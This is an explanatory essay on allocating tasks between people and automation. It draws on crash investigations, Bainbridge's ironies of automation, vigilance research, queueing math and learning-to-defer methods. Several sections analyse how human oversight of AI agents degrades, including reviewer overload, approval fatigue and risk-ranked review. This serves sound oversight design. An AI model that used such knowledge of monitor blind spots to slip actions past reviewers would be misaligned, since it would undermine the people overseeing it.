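# How Machines and Their Human Operators Degrade and Fail, and What That Means for Assigning Tasks

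## What it means to assign a task to a person or a machine

Task allocation, also called function allocation, means deciding which tasks in a system a person does, which a machine does and which they share. Designers face this decision whenever they automate something. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, defines automation as a device or system independently doing a job that a human used to do. Designers have often split the work by asking whether a person or a machine does each job better, the idea behind the Fitts list, a mid-century table of human and machine strengths. That comparison leaves out how people and machines get worse at their jobs, so designers who rely on it can assign a task to a person or machine that cannot do it.

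On the night of 24 February 2024, for example, a Ford Mustang Mach-E on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, hit a Honda that was stopped in the centre lane, and the Honda's driver died. The Ford was running BlueCruise, which steers and holds speed while the driver keeps both hands off the wheel. The driver's job was to watch the road constantly and take over when the system failed. Neither he nor the car braked before the crash. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, recovered data covering the last five seconds. According to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the driver looked mostly at the console screen during that time, and at the road for at most 0.4 seconds in total.

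Ford had designed the cruise control not to respond to stationary vehicles when the car was traveling above 65 mph, so at 74.7 mph it would not slow for the stopped Honda. At long range, the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge abutment for a stopped car, and Ford worried about how sudden, unnecessary braking would affect surrounding traffic. Emergency braking, a separate system, did not identify a hazard either. Ford told investigators that it would not have expected the system to identify a stationary vehicle as a hazard at that speed at night. The driver was therefore largely responsible for responding to stopped cars at highway speed, but the owner's manual did not mention the 65 mph limit.

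Ford had also mounted a camera on the steering column to monitor the driver's eyes. The system was designed to give its first alert after the driver looked away for five continuous seconds, but a 0.2-second glance at the road restarted the count. The software logged the driver as attentive throughout, and no alert sounded.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the driver's distraction and overreliance on the automation. The Honda was certainly avoidable, because a Chevrolet ahead of the Ford had swerved around it moments earlier. But the problem extends beyond this driver. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, a summary of its work on automated vehicles, reports that partial automation has considerable limitations in detecting hazards and that drivers can disengage for extended periods. This division of work therefore leaves the hazards the machine misses to a person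 who may have stopped looking.

### How performance gets worse

Degradation is a gradual loss of performance, for instance from a long time on task, a heavy workload, bad weather or unfamiliar inputs. A failure mode is a specific way in which a person or machine stops doing a task correctly. The cruise control failed by ignoring stationary vehicles when the car was moving fast, and the driver failed by watching the wrong thing. Both were silent failures, meaning they produced no alarm or visible sign, so someone would have had to check to find them.

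Machines can fail gradually or all at once. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, mentions both model drift, in which an AI system's performance declines over time, and complete breakdown, as in a power cut. A complete breakdown is at least easy to notice. Gradual failures can go unnoticed, and a good controller may make them harder to detect. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper on industrial control, describes how automatic control can "camouflage" a fault by correcting for its effects. If a tank is leaking, for example, the controller may keep opening the inlet valve to hold the level. The gauge stays steady until the valve is wide open, and by then the leak is too large for the valve to offset. Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously. Engineers had counted graceful decline among the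 advantages of people over machines, but she thought it was a bad quality in a computer that somebody has to monitor.

A machine and its human backup can also fail independently or from the same cause. Fog that obscures a camera's view will usually make it harder for the person behind the camera to see as well. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one condition causes both to fail.

Because of these differences, an average error rate is a poor guide to who should do what. If a person and a machine each get 10 cases in 1,000 wrong, but the machine makes all ten errors in one foggy hour and its wrong answers look just like its right ones, while the person's errors are scattered across the week, nobody would want to treat the two alike. The benefit of pairing them depends on whether they fail on the same cases. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on the same case about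 once in 10,000, but if their errors coincide, both will be wrong 10 times in 1,000, as often as either one alone.

The time it takes to recover from an error also matters. Bainbridge noted, citing a simulator study of pilots, that people controlling a process by hand often see the result of a slip within seconds and correct it. People make the same types of error when they set up automatic equipment, but without adequate feedback those errors can go uncorrected.

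Judging a monitor requires more than one score. Suppose a plant operator reviews 1,000 valve changes made by a control computer, 20 of them wrong. If she flags 16 of the 20, her detection rate, the share of real errors she catches, is 80%. If she also flags 49 of the 980 correct changes, her false alarm rate is 5%, but only 16 of her 65 flags, about one in four, point to a real error. She could catch more errors by flagging more changes, but she would also interrupt more correct ones. Ford faced the same trade-off with its cruise control. Above 65 mph, the system does not brake for bridge abutments that resemble stopped cars, but it also does not brake for actual stopped cars.

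Neither rate measures whether the operator could put things right. To do that, she needs situation awareness, which is knowing what is happening in the system, what it means and what is likely to happen next. For example, she sees that the pressure in a vessel is rising, realises that the computer has closed the wrong valve, and expects the safety valve to lift in about four minutes. If she notices only that the computer has closed the wrong valve, she has detected the error but may still respond to it wrongly.

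### Four stages of a task

Designers seldom give a machine a whole task. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided what a machine can take over into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The machine can do a little or nearly all of the work at each stage. A hospital monitor might only collect a patient's readings, or it might also combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a drug and run the pump that delivers it. The degree of automation is how much of this sequence the machine does. Parasuraman and his colleagues wanted designers to choose it deliberately because automation changes what people do rather than simply reducing their work.

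The stages help to locate a failure. In March 2018 a test vehicle run by Uber's automated-driving group killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and the software tracked her from then on, so acquisition worked. Analysis failed because the software never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed the software not to choose or carry out an emergency stop once a collision was imminent, and relied on the operator in the driver's seat to do so. The operator looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

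The operator was formally assigned only the last two stages, but she had to do all four, because nobody can choose an evasive action without first seeing the pedestrian and working out where she is going. Designers can easily miss this when they assign "intervention" to a person as though it were a separate job.

For San Antonio, some of the data needed for the same exercise is missing. The module that should have recorded how the sensors interpreted the Honda saved nothing from the crash, possibly because it lost power, so the NTSB could not establish whether any of the car's sensors had detected the Honda.

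### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave the best-known explanation of why designers keep creating jobs like these. In a five-page paper published in 1983, she based her argument on other people's studies of process plants and cockpits, with no experiment of her own.

Assigning tasks to people or machines begins with the designer's opinion of the operator. A designer who thinks people are unreliable will try to remove them by automating everything he knows how to automate. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that share only the fact that the designer could not see how to automate them. Removing the operator also does not remove human error, because the designer's mistakes can be a major source of trouble in operation.

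The operator also acquires two new tasks, monitoring the automatic process for errors and taking over when it goes wrong. Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator changes the output of a process smoothly, with few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and makes it oscillate around the target. Bainbridge pointed out that an expert who has spent a long time only monitoring may now control the plant like a novice, and that he will have trouble telling whether the oscillations come from a fault or from his own corrections. He is also likely to take over when something is already wrong, which demands more skill than normal operation does.

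Operators' knowledge of the plant also decays. People remember what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens, so they don't retain what they learn only in a classroom. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations of operators would not have those skills.

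An operator also needs to know what the plant is doing right now. She wrote that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A takeover, the moment when a person resumes control from a machine, may allow only a few seconds, so the person has to act on very little information.

The remaining task is monitoring, which Bainbridge thought was impossible for two unrelated reasons. The first was that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a source for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it, a claim she based on Norman Mackworth's experiments, published in 1950. An alarm can do the watching instead, but then someone must notice when the alarm stops working. The camera in the San Antonio Ford was such an alarm, and nobody in the car had reason to suspect it. Making operators write a log does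 not ensure that they pay attention, since people can copy down numbers without taking them in.

Her other reason would apply even if the person monitoring the computer never got tired. A company installs a computer because it can make decisions faster than a person and take more factors into account. The person therefore cannot recheck its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable. If the person's judgement was not good enough to make those decisions, their approval is probably not a reliable check on them.

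Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which need a person least often, may need the greatest investment in training that person. This is awkward for anyone automating to save money. She acknowledged limits to her argument. If a process is cheap and simple to shut down, the machine can shut it down and nobody has to take over. The problem arises when someone must keep the process going, as with an aircraft in flight.

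*The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that the discipline tends to treat variability in human performance as a liability to eliminate or control, even though hardly any of its usual remedies, including training, procedures and automation, would work without people who adapt. This is a fair warning about listing human weaknesses, and Bainbridge would probably have accepted much of it. She thought people could be impressive problem solvers when they weren't under time pressure, and she objected to the conditions under which designers ask them to solve problems. A list of human failures that left this out would support designers who want to remove the operator.

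### Overload and underload

A monitoring job can exceed a person's capacity because it has too few events to hold their attention (underload) or makes more demands than they have time to meet (overload). One rough measure of this load is utilisation, the share of an operator's time that demands for attention take up.

The Tempe operator was underloaded. She had been watching the car drive itself for about 19 minutes when it reached the pedestrian, and she was looking down towards her phone. In *Death By Uber 4*, a human-factors commentary on the investigation, Green argues that the loss of vigilance was inevitable after 72 routine completions of the test route, and he objects to the NTSB's naming the operator as the probable cause. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, though it also faulted Uber for doing too little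 about automation complacency, the tendency to check a machine less when it has so far been reliable. The finding about time is sound, but it covers only what an attentive person could have done, and Uber's arrangement depended on someone still being attentive after all those uneventful laps. People usually detect fewer rare signals the longer they keep watch, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement.

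People do not always tolerate underload. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. She also considered artificially raising the computer's failure rate to give operators more to find, but she thought this would be a mistake because they would stop trusting the system.

Checking a computer's work can overload an operator. Bainbridge cites a study by Arye Ephrath in which a computer aid made overall performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and had the extra work of checking the computer. Alarms can have a similar effect when too many go off together. But automation may help when a person is already busy. In experiments by Ephrath and Laurence Young, manual control gave better results than an autopilot when there was only one thing to control, but the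 autopilot did better in a complex cockpit simulator. A designer cannot tell whether automation will relieve an operator without knowing what else the operator is doing.

The two conditions can also follow each other within seconds. An operator who has had nothing to do all night hears an alarm and must stabilise the process and find the fault at once. Because the operator's skills are rusty, they have to make more corrections, which adds to the workload. Gaube and colleagues say that anyone in this position needs enough understanding to recognise that action is needed and enough control to carry it out. They warn that an organisation that supplies neither has made a person responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it.

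## Calculating what a human monitor adds and when workload cancels it

Simple arithmetic can show how much harm a person prevents by checking a machine. If the machine gets a share f of its actions wrong, and a person reviews every action and corrects a share d of the errors in time, the share that stays wrong is f(1 − d). The plant operator in the earlier example flags 16 of the 20 wrong valve changes among 1,000, so f is 2% and d is 80%. After her review, 0.4% of the changes, or 4 in 1,000, are still wrong. A correction counts only if it comes in time. The operator in Tempe looked up before the crash but too late to avoid it, so the error counts as missed.

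Reviews and false alarms offset some of the benefit of catching errors. Let c be the loss from one review, M the loss from an uncaught error, A the loss from a false alarm and a the false alarm rate. The average loss per action is fM without a monitor and c + f(1 − d)M + (1 − f)aA with one. A monitor is therefore worth having only if the harm she prevents, fdM, exceeds c + (1 − f)aA. If each of her 1,000 reviews takes one minute and each of her 49 false alarms wastes ten, she spends 1,490 minutes to catch 16 errors, or about 93 minutes per error. That time is well spent if a wrong valve setting can burst a pipe, but not if it only wastes a little steam.

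This assumes that false alarms waste time but do no damage. If the operator reverses every change she flags, her 49 false alarms become 49 new errors. With the four errors she missed, that makes 53 wrong settings, compared with 20 if the computer had worked alone.

A monitor who misses fewer errors can therefore still be worse overall. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) gives an example with language models as overseers. When they received a detailed record of how a system had reached its answer, their miss rate fell from 1.4% to zero, but their false alarm rate rose from 39% to 60%. Over 1,000 answers, half of them flawed, that means 7 fewer misses and 105 more false alarms. The detailed record is worth using only if a miss is at least 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. Few real systems get half their answers wrong, though. If only 10 of the 1,000 were flawed and the overseers' rates stayed the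 same, a miss would have to be about 1,500 times as harmful.

When errors are rare, most of a reviewer's work is checking false alarms. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a false alarm rate of 1% produces 10,000 false alarms in a million harmless actions. If there were also 100 harmful actions and the monitor caught 80, the reviewer would find one real error in every 126 flags.

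### When the person and the machine fail together

The formula works only if d describes the errors that this machine makes. Suppose a program misses 1% of the tumours on a set of scans, and a radiologist reading the same scans misses 10%. Multiplying the two rates suggests that both will miss 0.1%. But suppose the program misses mostly faint tumours, and the radiologist misses 60% of the ones it misses. Together they miss 0.6%, six times as many.

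The general rule is

P(both fail) = P(machine fails) × P(person fails | machine fails),

where the vertical bar means "given that". Multiplying the two average rates is correct only when the person is no more likely to fail on the machine's failures than on anything else.

The radiologist's overall miss rate barely shows the problem. Out of 10,000 tumours, the program misses 100, and she misses 60 of those. She also misses 940 of the other 9,900, or 9.5%. If she had missed the same share of the 100 that the program missed, her overall miss rate would have been 9.5% instead of 10%. A hospital would hardly notice that difference, yet it makes the pair about six times as likely to miss a tumour. The correlation between the two sets of misses is only 0.17, which most people would call weak.

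Common-cause failures follow the same rule. Suppose 1% of the hazards a remotely supervised vehicle meets appear in fog, where the machine fails on 80% of hazards and the supervisor misses 75%. In clear weather, the machine fails on 0.2% and the supervisor misses 9%. Suppose also that the two fail independently within each kind of weather. Over the year, the machine fails on about 1% of hazards and the supervisor misses about 10%, so multiplying those averages again gives a joint failure rate of 0.1%. The true rate is about 0.6%, and 97% of the joint failures happen in fog. A designer who multiplies the rates separately for each kind of weather gets the right answer. Keeping the vehicle off the road in fog would therefore help far more than training the supervisor to do better on clear days.

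Workload can also be the shared condition. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) describes a hypothetical submarine sailor who runs the combat control system while watching a cybersecurity display for a network of nearly a thousand nodes. The sailor is busiest in shallow water, among many other vessels and during frequent manoeuvres. An intrusion would also do the most damage then, and the crew would find it hardest to get help from shore. Because a miss becomes both more likely and more damaging under these conditions, multiplying the average damage from a miss by the average miss rate underestimates the expected harm.

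Reviewers are usually sent the cases the machine rates as riskiest. Conklin and his colleagues object that this treats a reviewer's capacity as constant. They propose estimating the sailor's load from data the submarine already records, such as whether it is tracking more than 15 contacts, and holding back low-value alerts when the load is high. They have not tested this, and they call the link between such data and the quality of human review a hypothesis.

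### Utilisation and queues

A monitor can also fail because the work arrives faster than anyone could do it. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output, expresses the limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs that need review, L is the time a proper review takes, and C is the reviewer time available. If 600 reports a day need two minutes each, a reviewer with 480 minutes has 1,200 minutes of work. She will probably catch fewer errors whether she reads 240 reports and skips the rest or gives all of them 48 seconds each.

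Staying under this limit does not guarantee a prompt response. Utilisation, ρ, is the arrival rate of requests multiplied by s, the mean time to handle one. If 30 requests arrive each hour and each takes a minute, the operator is busy half the time and ρ is 0.5. But requests arrive at uneven intervals, so some have to wait.

The basic result from queueing theory gives the average delay. Suppose requests arrive at random, one person handles them in order, and the handling times follow an exponential distribution, meaning that most are short and a few are long. A new request takes s to handle, plus another s on average for each request ahead of it. The average number ahead equals the arrival rate times the mean time to completion, T. So T = s + ρT, which rearranges to

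T = s/(1 − ρ).

At half load, a one-minute request takes two minutes on average from arrival to completion. Near full load, small increases in load lengthen this time sharply. It averages 10 minutes at 54 requests an hour (90% load) and 20 minutes at 57.

The mean also hides long delays. At half load, about one request in seven takes more than twice the two-minute average, which could be serious for a vehicle stopped on a level crossing. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a robot-learning paper, uses the measured time a person spent helping one robot to estimate the load from ten. Across four tasks, the operator's estimated utilisation ranges from 8.5% to 30.8%. The paper notes that these low averages put no limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times, and that nobody ran ten robots together.

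The formula holds only for requests that arrive independently, so it fails when a common cause triggers simultaneous alerts. If a network fault stops ten robots at once, the operator will finish helping the last one after about ten handling times, even if she had nothing to do all morning.

People also differ from the servers in queueing theory because their speed depends on how busy they are. *Modelling Human Attributes in Autonomous Systems Operations* (Wang and Kosowski, 2019), written for Australia's defence science agency, reviews simulations of people supervising military robots. In many of these the operator is a server in a queue, but human performance follows an inverted U, peaking at moderate load. Some modellers account for this by adding a delay before the operator notices a request whenever utilisation is too low or too high. At high load, a backlog can slow the operator down,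 which lengthens the backlog further. Even a small slowdown can cause long delays. If the operator who handles 54 requests an hour starts taking 66 seconds over each instead of 60, her utilisation rises from 90% to 99%, and the long-run mean time to completion rises from 10 minutes to 110.

Utilisation is an awkward measure of underload. The experiments that Wang and Kosowski reviewed counted operators as busy when they were making decisions, such as replanning a route, but not when they were monitoring. By that measure, an operator who has watched an uneventful screen for six hours has a utilisation of zero, even though she may be exhausted.

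As for the upper limit, *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. The queue formula has no threshold at 70%; mean completion time rises smoothly, from 3.3s at 70% load to 5s at 80%. The 70% figure comes from observing people, mostly in simulated vehicle control, and there is no particular reason to expect the same limit for someone reading contracts.

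### How many machines one person can handle

Engineers who want one person to run several robots use a related measure called fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, began with neglect time (NT), which is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. They then considered the effort of bringing it back, which in most cases comes down to interaction time (IT). The number of robots one person can run is

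fan-out = (NT + IT)/IT.

A robot that works alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help has a fan-out of ten, because one operator can help each of ten robots in turn while the other nine keep working.

Olsen and Goodrich warned against overinterpreting either neglect time or interaction time. An engineer can lengthen neglect time by slowing the robot down, since a slow robot takes longer to get into trouble. Interaction time tends to grow as robots are added, because the operator has to remember what each one was doing. They suggested checking the estimate by adding robots until the team stops improving. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood tested a version of the formula that divides the time a robot stays active by the time each interaction takes. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that the gains in Olsen and Wood's simulated search task levelled off at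 about eight robots, though its own experiments included tasks with no such plateau.

Designers still use the formula. *FleetScape* (2026), which describes a mixed-reality system for supervising drones, found in pilot sessions that a drone needed attention about every 263 seconds. Taking manual control took about 38 seconds, including 5 to work out what was going on. If every interaction took that long, the fan-out would be about seven. Other interactions took different amounts of time, so *FleetScape* used a weighted average and chose to test fleets of 5, 10 and 15.

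Fan-out is an optimistic upper limit. It is the number of robots at which the operator is busy 100% of the time, with each robot needing help at exactly the moment the previous one no longer does. Applying the 70% limit reduces the ten robots in the example to seven. The simple queue formula overstates the delay at full load, giving an infinite value. In a small fleet, robots stand idle while they wait and make no further requests, so the queue cannot grow forever.

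Cummings and Mitchell put the waiting into the formula. Their version is

fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1,

where WT is the time a vehicle waits before anyone attends to it. If each robot in the example waits an average of one minute, fan-out falls from 10 to 5.5. They counted two sources of waiting. A vehicle may be in a queue while the operator deals with another, or the operator may not have noticed that it needs help.

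To measure these delays, researchers had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. The drones flew themselves, and the participants changed plans when something unexpected happened. Delays from queueing averaged 35 seconds. Delays from not noticing averaged 264 seconds, and the researchers counted these only when the participant was doing nothing else. Not noticing accounted for 63% of all waiting time when there were few changes of plan and 72% when there were many. A standard queueing model leaves out this kind of delay because its server always detects a customer's arrival immediately.

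Including the waits cut the estimated number of drones per person by 36% to 67%, depending on which decision aid the participant had. The cut was smallest with the most automated version, in which the computer armed and fired weapons unless the person vetoed it within 30 seconds. Another version highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested ways to avoid them, but participants using it became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough, but the experiment shows that a tool meant to reduce workload can instead take up more of the operator's attention.

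### Reviewing fewer actions more carefully

If a reviewer's time is fixed, checking everything may catch fewer errors than checking a selection. Suppose an AI agent takes 1,000 actions, 10 of them wrong, and a reviewer has 250 minutes to check them. Reviewing them all gives her 15 seconds for each, and if she catches 20% of errors at that speed, she finds 2 on average. Reviewing only the 50 riskiest gives her five minutes for each. If those 50 include 6 of the errors and she catches 80% of them, she finds 4.8 on average.

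The gain comes from the ranking as well as the extra time. Fifty actions chosen at random would contain half an error on average, and she would catch 0.4. Reviewing only the top 50 beats full review if they contain more than 2.5 of the 10 errors. In the example, nobody reviews the other 950 actions, which contain four errors. If the program that took the actions also rates their risk, those four may be the ones it was most confident about. She could spend some of her time on a random sample of the 950, where she would catch few errors but would learn whether the ranking was missing many.

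Some evidence suggests that selection helps. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* reports a 2025 result in which sending only selected actions to human reviewers raised the detection rate by about 15% over sending everything, at a false alarm rate of 1%. It cautions that the gain might not hold at another false alarm rate. Machines with similar accuracy can also differ in how easily their errors can be singled out. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review on 39.2% of tasks and the other on 29.6%, a difference of almost 100 reviews per 1,000 tasks that a buyer comparing only accuracy would have missed. Presumably the second system's errors were easier to pick out.

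Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated what happens when the reviewer gets tired. The simulation used 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, such as deleting files or deploying software. A language model rated the risk of each action, and a simulated person reviewed those rated above a threshold. The reviewer was perfectly reliable up to a set capacity. Each review beyond it lowered their reliability by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. This is a crude model of approval fatigue, in which people approve an agent's requests by habit after seeing many routine ones.

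With a capacity of 25 reviews, sending all 125 actions to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. The best policy was to send 64% of the actions, which let 42% of the dangerous ones through. With a capacity of 50, the best policy was to send 72%, which let 22% through, compared with 39% when all were sent. In a separate calculation that left out fatigue and penalized the worst misses 50 times as heavily as a false alarm, sending almost everything gave the lowest total penalty.

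Turan says this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve and is not a finding about people. The best percentages are also specific to the test set. Turan chose mostly hard cases, so two-thirds of the actions were dangerous by Turan's labels. An agent whose actions are nearly all harmless would need a much lower rate of review.

### Learning to defer

Ranking actions by risk accounts for the machine's weaknesses but not the person's. In learning to defer, a branch of machine learning, researchers train a program to decide for each case whether the machine or the person should answer. Unlike a monitor, the person answers in place of the machine, and nobody checks the cases the machine answers.

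The idea grew out of programs that could decline to answer when they were unsure, which C. K. Chow described in 1957. David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel added the question of who answers next in *Predict Responsibly* (2018). If the person is likely to be wrong too, declining does not help. They showed that taking account of the person's strengths and biases can make the combined system more accurate and fairer than a fixed rule for declining. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, give the ideal rule in its standard form. Send case x to the person if

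P(person is right | x) ≥ P(machine's best answer is right | x).

For example, if the machine has a 70% chance of reading a blurred scan correctly and the radiologist has an 80% chance, the scan goes to her. If the chances for a sharp scan are 95% and 90%, it goes to the machine. A person who is less accurate than the machine on average can still improve the overall result, provided the program can identify the cases where that person is more accurate.

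Training a program to follow this rule is hard because the usual training methods need a quantity that changes smoothly, and the number of wrong answers, the obvious thing to minimise, changes in jumps. Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag found a substitute in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020). They treated "defer" as one more possible answer. Training rewards the correct answer, and also rewards "defer" whenever the person got that example right. Their substitute is consistent, which means that a program that minimises it perfectly also makes the fewest possible errors.

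The rule depends on the program's estimate of how likely it is to be right. If fog makes an image look like nothing in the training data and the program still assigns 99% confidence to its answer, it will keep the case, and the person will never see the failures that most need her attention.

The basic rule also doesn't limit how many cases the person gets. If she can handle only 50 a day, the program should send her the 50 where she is expected to improve the result most, weighted by how serious an error would be. In effect, it defers a case only when the expected benefit exceeds a threshold set by her capacity. Turan describes a system called DeCCaF that assigns cases to several people this way, with a limit on each person's capacity. But it assumes that a person's error rate stays the same however many cases they have already done.

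*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) removed that assumption. In its simulation, a person's accuracy rises briefly as they warm up and then falls along an S-shaped curve as they handle more cases. Cases that the machine handles do not tire them. Sending the person an easy case now can therefore make them worse at a hard one later. The program has to plan over the whole session, so its inputs include how many cases the person has already done. A penalty that adjusts during training keeps the number of cases the program defers to the person within a chosen range.

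Each method's score was its accuracy averaged over every split of the work, from all human to all machine. On a test of sorting small photographs into 100 categories, the new method scored 74.0 out of 100 and the best earlier method scored 71.0. On three other image collections, the advantage was between about 0.9 and 1.5 points. The advantage depended on how quickly the simulated person tired. When the methods were trained on the fatigue pattern used in the test, it was 5 points for someone who tired rapidly and less than 1 point for someone who stayed accurate throughout.

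Mou and her colleagues instead built a program that learns how a person's accuracy usually changes over a session and checks whether the person's recent answers were right. In tests on three simulated people based on volunteers who had labelled photographs, it was between 0.9 and 3.3 percentage points more accurate than a program that ignored time. The gains were similar when they replayed the volunteers' actual answers, though 200 answers per volunteer were too few to distinguish the smallest gain from zero. Most of the benefit came from knowing the usual pattern, since withholding all information about recent answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points. If people tire in a predictable way, a simple timetable might therefore do nearly as well.

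Recent answers matter more when someone has an unusual day, but the program can measure the person's accuracy only on the cases it sends them. If it stops sending cases because the person seems tired, it cannot detect when they have recovered. Mou and her colleagues suggest still sending an occasional case to check.

None of this shows how much fatigue-aware deferral would help in a hospital. In a test on chest X-rays, Mou and her colleagues took the pattern of decline from a study of tired junior radiologists, then exaggerated it to make differences between the methods visible. Zhang and colleagues took one curve from real readers, whose recall fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms, and applied it to a simulated person classifying slides of colon tissue. Neither study had a real person handle cases as the program deferred them.

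The fatigue models also leave out underload. In the simulation by Zhang and colleagues, someone who receives no cases all night is as fresh at the end of the shift as at the start. A program trained on that assumption would not account for the harm of leaving a person idle for hours and then sending them the hardest case of the week, which is the job Bainbridge warned about.

### Measuring the numbers

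Every result above depends on measured numbers, and f is already difficult to measure because people may not agree on what counts as an error. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, and the pragmatic one called 87 of the 125 actions safe while the cautious one called only 45 safe. A machine's error rate therefore depends on whose standard the organisation adopts.

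The chance that the person fails given that the machine has failed is harder still to estimate, because machine failures are rare. If a machine is wrong 1% of the time, 1,000 fully checked cases will contain about ten errors. If the monitor missed six of them, the 95% confidence interval for her true miss rate would run from about 31% to 83%, which is too wide to plan with. With 10,000 cases and 60 misses out of 100, it narrows to between 50% and 69%. Planting artificial errors is quicker, but if they are more obvious than the machine's, the test might give a miss rate of 10% when her miss rate on the machine's own errors is 60%. Reusing errors the machine has made would be a better test.

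A monitor's detection rate can also change when engineers change the machine. Suppose they halve its error rate from 1% to 0.5%. If the monitor still catches 80% of errors, undetected errors fall from 0.2% to 0.1% of cases. But she now has fewer errors to find and more reason to trust the machine. If her detection rate drops to 50%, undetected errors rise to 0.25% of cases, more than before the improvement. The system does worse than before whenever she catches fewer than 60% of errors. Only experiments with people can show whether a monitor's detection rate will fall that far.

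## Laboratory experiments on watching for rare events

How many errors a human monitor catches depends partly on how long she has been watching and how often errors occur. Psychologists have studied both since the 1940s, mostly with simple displays and no automation. Because participants have no machine to trust or distrust, these experiments show how waiting for rare events affects people apart from their trust in a machine.

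### Mackworth's clock test

During the Second World War, British airmen on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to pay attention, but they missed more submarines as each watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

Mackworth built the Clock Test, which Shalev describes in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*. A six-inch pointer moved around a plain white surface, one step every second. It skipped a step 12 times every half hour, or about once in 150 movements, and the participant had to report each skip. The longest sessions lasted two hours.

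Participants missed about 16% of the skips in the first half hour, 26% in the second, 27% in the third and 28% in the fourth. Shalev calls the decline in performance drastic. That is a fair description of the misses, which rose by about three-quarters, but participants still caught 72% of the skips in the last half hour.

Later work found that much of the loss happens early. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, compared 37 studies and found that the loss for stationary signals, such as a spot of light, was small and essentially complete in about 35 minutes. Moving signals like Mackworth's pointer produced larger losses, which Teichner attributed to tired eyes. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies Press research review written with tank crews in mind, reports that at least half of the final loss occurs in the first 15 minutes. Bainbridge's half-hour limit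 is slightly misleading because most of the decline has already happened by then.

### Lost sensitivity or a stricter criterion

A monitor who reports fewer errors may have become worse at telling errors from normal events or less willing to report something she is unsure about. Signal detection theory, which psychologists began applying to these experiments in the early 1960s, measures these two changes separately.

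The theory assumes that every event gives the observer some impression of being a signal. Real signals make a stronger impression on average, but there is overlap, so the observer sets a cutoff and reports whatever exceeds it. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions from signals and non-signals, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is how far the cutoff lies above the midpoint between them. If H is the detection rate and F is the false alarm rate, then

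d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1.

Suppose the plant operator from the earlier example starts her shift with a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%. An hour later, she catches only 60% of errors. Her false alarms help to show what has changed:

| | Detection rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
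|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the shift | 80% | 5% | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Later, with a stricter criterion | 60% | 1.3% | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Later, with lost sensitivity | 60% | 14.5% | 1.3 | 0.4 |

If her criterion has become stricter, her manager could recover the lost detections by getting her to report doubtful cases again. If she has lost sensitivity, reporting more cases would add even more false alarms, and she probably needs a rest or a clearer display.

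She may also have stopped looking, as the operator in Tempe did. If she spends a quarter of the hour on her phone, she reports nothing during that time, so her detection rate falls to 60% and her false alarm rate to 3.75%. The formulas then give a d′ of 2.0 and a c of 0.8, which looks like both lost sensitivity and a stricter criterion, even though neither changed while she was watching.

In 1963, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that observers became stricter about reporting a signal over time but did not lose sensitivity, while Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found that sensitivity did fall. The disagreement has continued since. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews about 75 years of this research and quotes a 1977 survey by John Swets, who found that observers consistently became stricter as time passed. Sensitivity fell in only some experiments, by about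 20%.

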